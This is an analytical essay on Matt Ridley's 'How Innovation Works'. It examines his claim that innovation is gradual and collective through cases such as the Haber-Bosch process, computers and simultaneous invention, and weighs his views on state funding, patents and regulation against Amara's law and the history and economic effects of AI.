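# Matt Ridley's How Innovation Works: Gradual Innovation, Hype and Artificial Intelligence

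## The book and its case that innovation is gradual and collective

*How Innovation Works: And Why It Flourishes in Freedom* is a history and theory of technical change by the British science writer Matt Ridley. Kirkus Reviews' *How Innovation Works* dates its US publication to 19 May 2020, and Georgina Capel's *How Innovation Works*, a literary agency's page for the book, dates its British publication to 25 June. Ridley had been in the House of Lords since 2013, as Robin Tatu notes in *Beyond Inspired Flashes*, and had served on the Lords' select committee on artificial intelligence, which reported in 2018. Calum Chace's review, *How Innovation Works*, describes seven chapters of case histories, from agriculture to AI, followed by five of analysis. The book's argument matters to disputes about AI because some forecasts have AI passing from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months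 or less, which would be unusual for a technology if Ridley is right about how technologies develop.

Ridley argues that new technology develops gradually and through many people's work. Econlib, an economics site, quotes his claim that innovation is "nearly always a gradual, not a sudden thing". He says people think otherwise partly because whoever makes a breakthrough has an incentive to exaggerate it and forget rivals and predecessors, and partly because the patent system rewards a named inventor.

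### Invention and innovation

Ridley uses "invention" to mean a new device, method or idea, whether or not anyone uses it. He uses "innovation" to mean the work of developing an invention until it is "practical, affordable, reliable and ubiquitous" (quoted in American Scientist's review) enough to be worth using.

The history of nitrogen fertilizer shows the difference. Air is mostly nitrogen, but the atoms sit in tightly bound pairs that plants cannot use. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber invented a laboratory method of combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, which can be turned into fertilizer. The chemical company BASF then assigned Carl Bosch to make ammonia by the tonne. Haber's best catalysts, osmium and uranium, were too scarce or too costly for industry, so Bosch's colleagues ran thousands of tests until they had a cheap one based on iron. Hot hydrogen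 under pressure weakened the steel of the reactors, so Bosch redesigned them with a soft-iron lining. The first full-scale plant opened in 1913. Ridley concludes, in a line Chace quotes, that "far more ingenuity was needed during Bosch's perspiration than during Haber's inspiration." The process kept improving long after Bosch. According to passages from the book that the blog muratbuffalo reproduces in *How innovation works and why it flourishes in freedom*, ammonia plants now use about a third of the energy per tonne that they used in Bosch's day, and the process supplies about half the fixed nitrogen in an average person's food.

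Innovation is gradual partly because of how Ridley defines it. If it means making a thing cheap and reliable, it will take years in almost any field, even if the invention itself was sudden. His more contestable claim is that inventions have no sudden beginning either, and to support it he needs to explain where they come from.

### Recombination, trial and error

In Chapter 8, Ridley writes that every technology is a combination of other technologies. A new one begins through recombination, when somebody joins parts that already work in a new way, so it tends to happen where people meet and trade. The evidence in muratbuffalo's extracts includes Pacific fishing tackle, which was more varied on islands with more trading contacts. Tasmania's people, by contrast, fell behind in innovation after rising seas cut them off.

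People then try variants, often without understanding why any of them should work. In 1716 Lady Mary Wortley Montagu saw women in Turkey scratching pus from a mild smallpox blister into the skin of healthy people. She had her own children treated the same way. Nobody could explain the protection until Louis Pasteur's work in the late nineteenth century, as Quillette's review, *How Innovation Works*, recounts.

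Most variants fail, and people drop them. Competitors copy the successful ones and keep changing them, and much of the improvement in cost and performance accumulates at this stage. Charles Parsons's steam turbine converted about 2 per cent of a coal fire's energy into electricity, while a modern combined-cycle gas turbine converts about 60 per cent of the energy in gas.

Ridley's account of innovation is deliberately close to Darwin's account of evolution. Most innovation, he writes in a line that Econlib quotes, "consists of the non-random retention of variations in design". Tinkering corresponds to mutation, the choices of customers and users to selection, and copying to inheritance. Innovation arises from many separate trials and exchanges with no central plan. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas Thomas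 Edison knew what he wanted from a lamp filament and searched accordingly.

Ridley also qualifies the analogy with an idea from the Swiss biologist Andreas Wagner, which complicates the account of innovation as small steps. Biologists picture possible organisms as points on a landscape, where height stands for how well each one survives. Natural selection keeps changes that lead uphill, so a lineage that moves by single mutations can get stuck on a low hill when every route to a higher one first goes down through a valley of worse designs. Recombination can cross the valley because mixing two parents' genes can produce offspring that differ from both in many places at once, using pieces that have each already worked in a living body. Ridley quotes Wagner's conclusion that recombination is up to a thousand times more likely than random mutation "to preserve life". In an endorsement on the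 University of Zurich's *Lab Research* page, Ridley calls the idea of genomes "leaping across the adaptive landscape to new peaks" a fresh concept, and finds parallels in human innovation.

If that also applies to technology, a new design can differ greatly from every earlier one, provided its parts are sound. Ridley's theory includes both gradual change in components and leaps in what people build from them, and the two are compatible.

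### The computer and Moore's law

No single machine was clearly the first computer, the subject of much of chapter 6. The usual candidate is ENIAC, which began running at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945. But ENIAC counted in decimal, while modern machines use binary, and its operators originally had to rewire it for each new problem. An American court later held that its makers, among them John Mauchly, had derived the basic idea from John Atanasoff, who had built a smaller machine in Iowa. Colossus, a British codebreaking machine, was running a year before ENIAC. It was digital and programmable, though its designers never intended it for general use. The Manchester Baby, which ran its first program in June 1948, kept that program in the same electronic memory as its data, as computers do now, but it was a test rig with room for 32 words.

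The ideas behind the computer also came from many people. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936. Claude Shannon showed soon afterwards that electrical switches could carry out logic, and John von Neumann set out the stored-program design in 1945. Grace Hopper, who had programmed the Harvard Mark I during the war, later wrote early compilers, the programs that translate human-readable instructions into machine code. The date of the computer's invention differs depending on whether the definition requires an electronic digital machine, a general-purpose one or one with a stored program. Ridley concludes that nobody deserves to be called its inventor, and he compares looking for the moment of invention to looking for the moment "when a child becomes an adult".

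Ridley's story of the computer is convincing evidence that innovation is collective, but weaker evidence that it is gradual. The computer has no exact date of invention, but all the machines in the story date from roughly 1939 to 1948, so it was invented within about a decade.

Ridley's other evidence from computing is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. Ridley reads the record as about fifty years of steady doubling, with no jump when the transistor or the integrated circuit arrived. Moore's own count cannot establish that there was no jump, because it begins with the integrated circuit. That would take a longer series, such as computing power per dollar, that includes earlier kinds of hardware. The change of hardware just before the transistor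 also fits the claim badly. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical machine, did about three additions a second in 1944, and ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, did about 5,000 the following year. Steady growth can also be fast, since doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies the starting figure by more than 33 million.

### Several inventors at once

If inventions are built from parts and knowledge that many people share, several people should often arrive at the same one independently at about the same time. Ridley thinks this simultaneous invention is the rule. By the book's count, 21 people had designed or critically improved the incandescent light bulb by the end of the 1870s, including Joseph Swan in England, Marcellin Jobard in Belgium and Alexander Lodygin in Russia. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted telephone designs to the patent office on the same day in 1876.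 Quillette also quotes a tally of six inventors or discoverers of the thermometer, five of the electric telegraph and three of the hypodermic needle.

Systematic lists of such cases go back to 1922, when William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley builds on this study, which he calls the classic one, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). He argues that the overwhelming majority of inventions, including pioneering ones, come from people working independently at roughly the same time. His explanation is close to Ridley's. For example, a sudden fall in the price of batteries gives everybody the same opportunity at once, and in a long chain of improvements "the thirteenth step in a multi-stage inventive process" will probably follow soon after the twelfth, whoever takes it.

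A list of 148 cases proves that simultaneous invention happens, but without the total number of inventions, we can't tell how common it is. Lemley's footnotes point to a more sceptical reading of the history by Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner (1983).

The sharpest attack came from John Howells, a business scholar, and Ron Katznelson, a technology executive, who examined four of Lemley's 33 cases and reported serious errors in each. Lemley had written that William Sawyer and Albon Man invented the light bulb and that Edison merely found a better filament. The critics replied that the courts had found the Sawyer and Man patent invalid, that their lamps lasted only a few hours, and that Edison's invention was the basis for a lamp that lasted a hundred times longer. In a later rejoinder in IPWatchdog (2011), they added that discoveries such as oxygen and evolution are not inventions. They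 argued that simultaneous invention should be measured by the number of interferences, the proceedings in which the US patent office settled rival claims to one invention, and that it is very rare by that measure.

In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley answered that four cases out of 33 do not refute the thesis, that the critics had not disputed his accounts of the telegraph, the telephone and the computer, and that they had ignored Swan's competing bulb. The critics asked why anyone should trust the other 29 cases when all four they checked had failed. The four were not a random sample, so their failure rate may not hold for the rest, but some of the errors look real. For instance, the critics say Lemley implied that Alexander Fleming held patent rights over penicillin, when no such patent existed.

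Much of the disagreement is about how narrowly to define an invention. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, whose comment appears in IPBiz's *More on "myths" surrounding simultaneous independent invention* (2017), reads Lemley as making a historical claim, that Edison built on other people's ideas far more than the public supposes, and considers the exact scope of the patents irrelevant to it. Patent law defines inventions much more narrowly. Many people invented a glowing filament in a glass bulb, but perhaps only one laboratory invented the particular lamp that made electric lighting profitable. Interference counts surely miss some rivals, since they include only those who filed overlapping claims. Still, the critics' point is awkward for Ridley, because a lamp that lasts long enough to be worth buying is what he means by innovation. Edison's help came largely from inside Menlo Park, where he had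 assembled a team of 200. That supports the view that innovation is collective, but not the view that rivals everywhere were about to arrive at the same product.

### How far the evidence reaches

Ridley uses "gradual" to mean several things at once: many contributors, small design changes, steady improvement in performance, and slow adoption. The case histories best support the claim that innovations have many contributors, but the other meanings do not follow from that claim.

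A small change of design can bring a large change in performance. James Watt realised that a Newcomen steam engine wasted three-quarters of the energy in its steam on reheating a cylinder that cold water had just chilled. He added a separate vessel in which the steam could condense while the cylinder stayed hot. This modest addition to an engine some fifty years old saved a very large amount of coal. Edison's lamp is a similar case. By the usual accounts, a carbonised thread burned for less than two days in late 1879, and bamboo filaments were lasting more than a thousand hours within about a year. The workshop got there by testing one fibre after another, though the improvement would have looked like a jump to a buyer of lamps.

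Ridley chose the book's stories to illustrate a thesis. Stories about innovators fill more than 60 per cent of the book, by American Scientist's estimate, and it has no footnotes. A fair test would fix a list of technologies in advance, choose a measure for each, and count how often the measure jumped. Without such a test, the thesis is hard to refute, because a historian who looks closely enough can find predecessors for anything. I don't think Ridley acted in bad faith, and his "nearly always" allows for exceptions, but the book gives no way to estimate how common they are.

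Simultaneous invention is evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had missed the patent office that day, the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But simultaneous invention doesn't show how quickly telephones improved or spread. Competition may even speed up innovation, since Lemley suggests that inventors work faster when they fear losing a race to a competitor.

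Ridley addresses the most obvious counterexample, the Wright brothers' flight on 17 December 1903, which by the standard account was the first controlled flight in a powered aeroplane. He answers that nothing could have been more gradual. The first flight that day lasted seconds and was barely more than a hop. It needed a stiff headwind, and it followed a failed attempt a few days earlier and years of work on gliders, during which the brothers put together the necessary skills and parts one at a time. The aeroplane was also not yet much use. Orville Wright did not make two flights of more than an hour in one day until September 1908, at Fort Myer near Washington, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown did not cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919.

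The reply is a good answer to the idea that the aeroplane came from nowhere. It also shows how broadly the word "gradual" is used, since it covers both the sixteen years from a short flight to an ocean crossing and the half century from Newcomen's engine to Watt's.

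## Governments, patents and the reception of the book

In a 2018 lecture, Ridley said that because innovation is bottom-up, government "should focus on removing things that stop it" (quoted in DBx, 2019, *Quotation of the Day*, a post on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek). Most reviewers accepted that innovation is gradual and collective, but they argued far more about what governments should do.

### Why nobody can plan innovation

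A planner would have to know in advance what people will want and which designs will work. Ridley argues that nobody knows either. DBx (2020) reproduces a passage near the end of the book in which he writes that "neither human wishes nor the means of their satisfaction are easy to anticipate".

The argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that millions of people each have a little of the knowledge an economy needs, and no central office can collect it. Ridley likes to illustrate this with the ten million people who eat lunch in London on a normal day, though nobody is in charge of feeding them. In an interview with Nick Cater, *The Science of Innovation*, he said that a "London lunch commissioner" would order the wrong food. A café that orders too much smoked salmon changes its order the next day, or eventually goes bust and loses its customers to somebody else.

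Even experts guess badly about new technology. Michael Rosen, reviewing the book in *Promoting the Useful Arts* (The New Atlantis, 2020), recalls that *Engineering Magazine* doubted in 1909 that the aeroplane would ever be a commercial vehicle. Martin Cooper, whom many credit with inventing the mobile phone, said in 1981 that cellular phones would never be cheap enough to replace wired ones.

If forecasts are this poor, Ridley argues, a society does best by letting many people try things and customers choose. Econlib identifies "directionality" as the point on which he differs from his opponents, who believe that decisive action can steer technology towards a goal. Ridley also argues that innovation does better under fragmented government. Renaissance Italy and the city-states of ancient Greece were inventive, while the Ming and Ottoman empires stifled new technology.

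The argument works better against choosing products than against choosing goals. Carl Bosch's team at BASF ran more than 20,000 trials, according to Air Mail's review, all toward one goal set by the company. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several ways of making bomb fuel at once because nobody knew which would work. Both projects used trial and error under central direction. Providing lunch is a different kind of problem because the planner doesn't know what people want.

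### The dispute with Mazzucato

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argued for government direction of innovation in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). Private investors, she argues, avoid research that is very uncertain and may take decades to pay off, so the state takes the early risks and companies build on the results. Her best-known example is Apple. She credits research support from the government and military for "nearly every state-of-the-art technology found in the iPod, iPhone and iPad", in a passage quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's post "The Entrepreneurial State" (2013). The US Defense Department funded the network that the internet grew out of and built the satellite navigation system GPS.

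Mazzucato answered her critics in general in the IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020). She argued that the state can pursue hunches well, since it was spending billions on GPS long before any taxi company needed it. She also denied wanting central planning. She wants the state to invest early, give the economy a direction, and ensure that the public shares in the returns, for instance through drug prices that reflect what taxpayers have already spent.

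Ridley replies first that railways developed in Britain without state direction. The Napoleonic wars had made horses scarce, so coal-mine owners turned to locomotives. Their engineers solved the design problems one by one until George and Robert Stephenson built a 25-mile line in 1825. In passages that Chace quotes, Ridley finds it strange to suppose that innovation needed the state in the twentieth century when it hadn't in the nineteenth. Government spending rose from 10 to 40 per cent of national income, he argues, so some of the money was bound to reach important technologies. He calls the belief that government is the main actor "an essentially creationist approach to an essentially evolutionary phenomenon".

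Ridley conceded to Cater that GPS came out of a government programme, but doubted that such programmes are good value. His example is Samuel Langley, who built an aeroplane in secret with a large federal grant and saw it fall into the water days before the Wrights flew. The book also contrasts the R100, a successful British airship built by a subsidiary of the private company Vickers, with the government's R101, which crashed in 1930. This comparison is a poor test of public funding, because the R100 was built under a government contract.

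The nineteenth century shows that innovation can flourish without much state direction, although the state was more involved than Ridley implies. Congress paid for Samuel Morse's telegraph line from Washington to Baltimore, and Parliament gave railway companies the power to take land from unwilling owners. We also can't infer from the success of railways whether private firms would have built GPS. AIER, a free-market institute whose reviewer called the book a masterpiece, takes from it the argument that such technologies were either mostly private or so ripe that somebody would have produced them anyway. But the main rival to GPS in the 1980s was GLONASS, which was also a government project, run by the Soviet Union. A private company would have had to launch a fleet of satellites before it had any customers.

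Ridley's statistical evidence is a 2003 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to Air Mail, the study found that business spending on research drives growth and government spending on research doesn't. Rosen describes the finding as a comparison between research done by businesses and research done by public institutes. The difference matters because a government can pay a company to do research. A comparison of growth rates may also miss research that takes thirty years to produce benefits, which is the kind Mazzucato thinks only the state will fund.

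Several reviewers thought Ridley had neglected government's contributions to innovation. Inside Higher Ed complained that he discounts its part in the transistor, the laser, the internet and the smartphone. In a *Washington Post* review that Joe Patti (2020) quotes at length in *Innovation Results From Hard Work And Funding*, Jon Gertner says the book omits the National Science Foundation grant that helped Google's founders and wrongly minimises the Energy Department's research on fracking in the 1970s. The transistor came from Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone monopoly that the government had authorised.

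These objections are mostly to Ridley's policy, because a technology can develop gradually through the work of many people while taxpayers fund it. Bell Labs is harder to reconcile with the theory itself, which includes the claim that big companies are bad at innovation unless competition forces them to innovate. Neither side has settled which approach gives better value for money, which would require counting the failures of both public and private projects.

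### Patents

Ridley's case against patents follows more directly from the theory. If new technology comes from recombination, the owner of a patent on one part can block or charge anyone who wants to combine it with something else. Rory Sutherland (2020) agrees with Ridley for this reason in *Saying yes slowly is what's hampering progress today*, a review for *The Spectator*. And if several people were about to invent the same thing anyway, the public grants a monopoly and gets little in return.

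Ridley's main historical example is James Watt, who had to find an alternative to the crank because James Pickard had patented it. Watt then defended his own patents fiercely. Ridley says that experiments with steam multiplied once Watt's main patent ended in 1800, and that Lancashire cotton spinning and American steamboats advanced through sharing. According to a figure from the book that Air Mail repeats, patent litigation outside chemistry and pharmaceuticals costs four times what patent holders receive.

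Rosen accepts Ridley's gradualism and most of his case against regulation, but rejects his case against patents. He cites a 2009 article by George Selgin and John Turner, who found no significant rise in the efficiency of steam engines in the early 1800s, and faster improvement before the patent expired than historians had thought. Rosen argues that inventors would keep more of their methods secret without patents, which require them to publish. He also doubts Ridley's alternative of cash prizes. The Royal Society of Arts awarded them for a century, concluded that they had done little for technology, and turned to supporting patents.

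The reviewer for IPWatchdog, a site that generally defends patents, argues that they help small firms. A start-up with no factory and few customers can use a patent to raise money or to license its idea to a much larger company. The reviewer adds that software, which Ridley admires for its sharing, has the most dominant monopolies. The review also attacks Ridley's sources, above all an estimate by James Bessen and Michael Meurer that patent assertions had direct costs of $29 billion in 2011. Rosen, who also defends patents, relies on another work by Bessen and Meurer for his account of Watt's Britain.

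Ridley makes a good case for weaker patents in software and electronics, but a poor one for drugs. His own figure leaves out chemistry and pharmaceuticals, and a new drug may cost billions to develop and very little to copy. His argument from simultaneous invention also has a gap, because the prospect of a patent may be one reason so many people are working on the same invention.

### Regulation and precaution

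Ridley doesn't want to abolish regulation. In the book he defends innovators' freedom "so long as they do not harm others", and Tatu quotes his call for a regulatory state that allows trial and error "while keeping us safe". On Free Thoughts, a libertarian podcast, he said in 2020 that medical innovation has to be "rule-based and careful". He gave the example of Cutter Laboratories, whose polio vaccine contained live virus and paralysed or killed some recipients.

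Ridley objects to regulatory delay. Sutherland wants a line from the book above every bureaucrat's desk: "It's not saying no that's the problem: it's saying yes ..." On Free Thoughts, Ridley put the average approval time for a medical device at 20 months in America and 70 in Europe, and said the greater loss is the devices that nobody submits because of the cost. His extreme example is nuclear power, where regulators and the public tolerate no errors, so engineers cannot experiment and the industry has not found ways to reduce its costs.

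Ridley is more hostile to the precautionary principle, which he says lets European regulators treat a new product as dangerous until someone proves it safe. He blames it for Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. As a historical parallel he cites coffee, which rulers from Mecca to Sweden banned in the name of health or order, while wine merchants lobbied against it as a competitor.

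Coffee is a convenient example because it turned out to be fairly harmless. Thalidomide would be a counterexample. Frances Kelsey, an American drug reviewer, kept asking for more evidence about the sedative in 1960 and 1961, and the delay spared the United States most of the birth defects that followed its sale in Europe. American Scientist similarly objects that Ridley shows little concern about risk. He claims there are no good scientific arguments against fracking or vaping, and the book has no footnotes, so readers have to check this for themselves. The objection applies to his theory as well as to policy, because trial and error is a good way to learn only when people can survive and correct the errors.

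### What reviewers made of the theory

Many of the warmest reviews came from people who share Ridley's politics. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, called the book brilliant. Sutherland, who describes free markets as the greatest problem-solving mechanism ever devised, called it wonderful. Agreement from opponents is better evidence that the historical argument is persuasive. IPWatchdog's reviewer grants that most inventions may have had no "ah-ha!" moment. Gertner, who places the book on the "libertarian right", thought its most important chapters were those on patterns of innovation. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and found its case for trial and error over inspiration convincing.

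The most serious criticism of the theory concerns Ridley's method. Rolf Mueller (2021), an agricultural economist who recommends the book to students, calls the way Ridley gets from stories to general insights "a black box". He suspects that some of the insights come from Ridley's earlier books. Quillette's reviewer had the opposite impression, that Ridley studied the history first and then found that common beliefs were mistaken.

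One academic reviewer complained that the book distinguishes poorly between invention and innovation. Ridley does use more than one definition. One that Mueller quotes, from the economist Edmund Phelps, defines an innovation as a new method or product that becomes a practice "somewhere in the world". Elsewhere the book requires an innovation to be ubiquitous. Electric light would qualify in the early 1880s by the first definition and decades later by the second, so the choice of definition affects how gradual the innovation looks. The same reviewer doubted that rivals always arrive soon. Charles Babbage had worked out much of scientific management long before Frederick Winslow Taylor, but he lacked Taylor's drive and connections, and about sixty years passed before the field developed.

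Ridley expects China to innovate faster than anywhere else in the coming decades. He attributes this to its entrepreneurs' freedom from petty rules, as long as they don't annoy the Communist Party. Chace objects that the party and state are often closely involved in business. He describes a factory owner in Shenzhen whose local authority liked the jobs he created and re-zoned some of his land for housing, after which banks lent to him freely. If innovation thrives under that arrangement too, political freedom may matter less than Ridley thinks, and competition more.

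Other criticisms do not concern gradualism. Ridley says that cash machines did not reduce the number of bank tellers in America. Chace replies that deregulation had temporarily increased the number of branches, and that tellers are now disappearing. Reviewers also dispute Ridley's claim that the West faces an "innovation famine". AIER's reviewer points to financial technology and to start-ups in Stockholm and Tel Aviv. Chace notes that Ridley's main evidence for a slowdown is that cars and aeroplanes are no faster than they were forty years ago, but that rapid progress has often moved from one field to another, such as from canals to railways and later to electricity.

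## Amara's law and what the book says about AI

Amara's law is the observation that people overestimate a technology's impact in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Ridley thinks this happens because an invention that needs years of work before it is cheap and reliable will disappoint anyone who expected to use it straight away. In a passage that muratbuffalo quotes, he calls the sequence of excitement, disappointment and late, large impact the "Amara hype cycle".

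Roy Amara was a computer scientist who ran the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Nobody knows when he first made the remark. Ridley wrote about it in a column for *The Times*, *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, and added a note from Paul Saffo, who had worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo guessed that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. He said Amara considered it an observation, not a law, and was uncomfortable with it bearing his name. According to Saffo, vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s, and Everett Rogers covered the same lag in *Diffusion of Innovations* in the early 1960s. Amara stated the idea crisply and applied it to business forecasting.

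The research firm Gartner has published a better-known "hype cycle" since 1995, as O'Reilly's *Why artificial intelligence is different from previous technology waves* notes. Its analysts place technologies on a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to a plateau of ordinary use. The curve tracks expectations over time, whereas Amara compared expectations with what the technology eventually did. A technology could therefore fit his law without any slump, as long as early forecasts were too high and later ones too low. Ridley's version includes the slump, so it is closer to Gartner's than its name suggests.

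### The fifteen-year rule

Ridley's main cases are the internet, the human genome and GPS. Enthusiasm for the internet in the 1990s ended in the dotcom crash of 2000, and the changes people had expected came later. When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in 2000, Bill Clinton said that his generation's grandchildren might know cancer only as a constellation. Ten years later genomics had produced little of medical use, but by the time Ridley wrote the column, gene therapy and gene editing were beginning to prove medically useful. The US military launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 and nearly cancelled the programme in the 1980s. GPS proved its worth in the 1991 Gulf War and later reached cars and phones.

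If people expect too much at first and too little later, they must be about right at some point in between. Ridley puts that point at 15 years "these days", with expectations too high for the first ten years and too low by the twentieth.

Ridley's own examples fit the rule loosely. For the internet he starts counting in 1984, when William Gibson imagined a world of linked computers in his novel *Neuromancer*. He says this vision looked overrated 15 years later, but according to the rule, that is when people should get it about right. Richard Trevithick built a steam locomotive in 1802, and the Stephensons' railway opened 23 years later.

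The rule also depends on when a technology begins, and AI has no agreed starting date. It could be 1956, when the field got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College; 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the current boom; or 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Start of the clock | Ten years on | Fifteen years on | What the rule implies about expectations in December 2026 |
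|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 1966 | 1971 | Much too low |
| 2012, AlexNet | 2022 | 2027 | About right |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 2032 | 2037 | Too high |

The earlier dates don't fit what happened either. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Forecasts should have become about right by 1971, but a few years later an AI winter began, a period when funding and interest collapsed after promises failed. If we count from 2012, the low point should have come around 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Gartner's dates raise a similar problem. It placed machine learning at the peak of expectations in 2016, and in June 2024 it reported that generative AI had just passed the peak, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment*. Whether that is one cycle or two depends on whether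 generative AI counts as a new technology.

### How many technologies follow the cycle

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended a 2016 study by the investor Michael Mullany, using many years of Gartner's hype cycle placements to trace what became of each technology. It found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through despondency to widespread use. About six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out.

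Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a bust. Carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers generated excitement, then disappointment, and have not recovered. The data are soft because they record Gartner's judgment of what other people think, and a technology that has not recovered yet may still do so. Gartner's lists also include many minor products, and a technology as broad as electricity may well recover more often than they do. Still, Ridley chose his examples from technologies he already knew had succeeded. Someone judging a technology in the trough doesn't know whether it will succeed, and on these figures a cynic who dismisses it as hype is right more often than not.

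The study is weaker evidence against Amara's own observation, because it did not compare forecasts with eventual impact. But it does count against treating disappointment with AI as a sign that success is coming.

### Electric motors and productivity

Electricity provides the best evidence for a long lag. Ridley notes that inventors had perfected bulbs, dynamos and motors by 1885, but that electricity did not transform factories until the early twentieth century. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

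A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building, so machines had to stand close to the shafts. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gain came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. But few would tear down a sound factory to do this, so the change had to wait for old factories to wear out. American manufacturing productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s.

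Ridley instead attributes the lag to the invention, which is not yet cheap or reliable enough. In David's account, the motors worked well, and much of the delay came from the factories. If David's account also applies to AI, companies could have very capable models for years before their output per worker rises much.

Computers followed a similar course. MoneyWeek's *The AI boom is on borrowed time* quotes Neil Shearing of Capital Economics, who points out that the information technology of the 1980s and early 1990s did not raise American productivity until the late 1990s. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is less confident that such gains always come. In Chicago Booth's *Ship in a bottle*, he says that the web and the personal computer, "astoundingly powerful technologies", produced about a decade of productivity growth, mostly in the United States.

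Companies have adopted AI faster than they adopted electric motors. The Economist reported in 2024 that 5.1 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than earlier that year. By August 2025 the Census Bureau's figure had nearly doubled. The numbers are much higher in surveys that count any use of AI. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

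Spending has since grown very quickly. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Google's cloud revenue was up 82 per cent on the year, and attributed this to demand for AI. This growth shows what customers expect from AI, and perhaps what some already get, but not whether the average firm has become more productive. Ridley and David would both predict the lack of a productivity gain three years after ChatGPT, but we would also see it if AI were overrated, so we can't yet tell from these figures which explanation is right.

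### The book's history of AI

In the part of chapter 6 called "Machines that learn", Ridley begins his history of AI with researchers who had promised thinking machines since 1956 and repeatedly disappointed their funders. In the column, he describes people who rushed into the field to found great enterprises and then "slunk back into philosophy departments". That changed in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He attributes the change to new software, chips from the video-games industry and a much larger supply of data.

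This is a good example of recombination. Nvidia designed its graphics chips to draw scenes in games, which requires many simple calculations at once, and neural networks use the same kind of arithmetic. AlexNet's makers trained it on two gaming cards, using more than a million labelled photographs that other researchers had collected.

Ridley is hesitant in the book, writing that after so many false starts AI might be "on the brink of not fading away". He had been bolder in the column, where he wrote that deep learning seemed to be "on the brink of something special". Quillette's reviewer attributes a stronger view to him than either, saying that he puts AI in the "underestimated" phase of Amara's law and blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, in the "overestimated" phase. The reviewer's version has turned out to describe AI in May 2020 better than Ridley's own wording. OpenAI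 published its paper on GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends, nine days after the book came out in America.

Ridley gets some of the technical history wrong, dating backpropagation to the early 1990s and connecting it with unsupervised learning. Backpropagation trains a neural network by comparing its output with the right answer, then working backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, so that the program can adjust them all. In this standard form it is supervised learning, because somebody has to supply the right answers. According to *Neuron Makers*, an online history of the field, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known paper on it in *Nature* in 1986. Other people had worked out the mathematics earlier.

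Ridley may have confused it with a method that Hinton published in 2006. *Neuron Makers* explains that in this method each layer first learned to reconstruct the patterns in the layer below, without being given any right answers, and backpropagation then fine-tuned the whole network.

The correct date supports Ridley's general case but weakens his fifteen-year rule. Hinton himself says, in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, that people overhyped backpropagation in the 1980s. AlexNet came 26 years after the *Nature* paper, and in that time the method changed less than the chips and data.

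Ridley also says, wrongly, that nobody taught AlphaGo the rules of Go. Its programmers built them in, since the program chose moves by simulating how a game might continue. According to DeepMind's 2016 paper, the company first trained AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then had it play against itself. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games but still had the rules. MuZero, described in 2019, was DeepMind's first program to learn Go without being given the rules.

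In the column, Ridley wrote that Andrew Ng invented the graphics processing unit, a mistake he did not repeat in the book. There he names Nvidia, which popularised the term in 1999. Ng, a computer scientist, helped to show in 2009 that such chips could train neural networks much faster.

### The forecasts so far

Ridley wrote that "nobody – yes, nobody – is an expert at" technological forecasting. Rosen observed in The New Atlantis that Ridley makes forecasts anyway. Some of them are specific enough to check.

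Ridley's forecast about jobs has held so far, though less securely than in 2020. In a passage that Chace quotes, he calls it the safest bet "for the moment" that AI will augment people rather than replace them. He dropped that qualification in an Oxford lecture in December 2020, saying of automation stealing jobs, "It doesn't happen. It won't happen" (Ridley 2020). Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on employment. But using American payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting the worker.

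Ridley's claim that teams of humans and computers play the best chess has not held up, and it was already doubtful when he made it. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament that included grandmasters. Programs have since become far stronger than any human, so a human partner has to know when to overrule a much better player. In correspondence chess, which allows computer help, most games between top players now end in draws.

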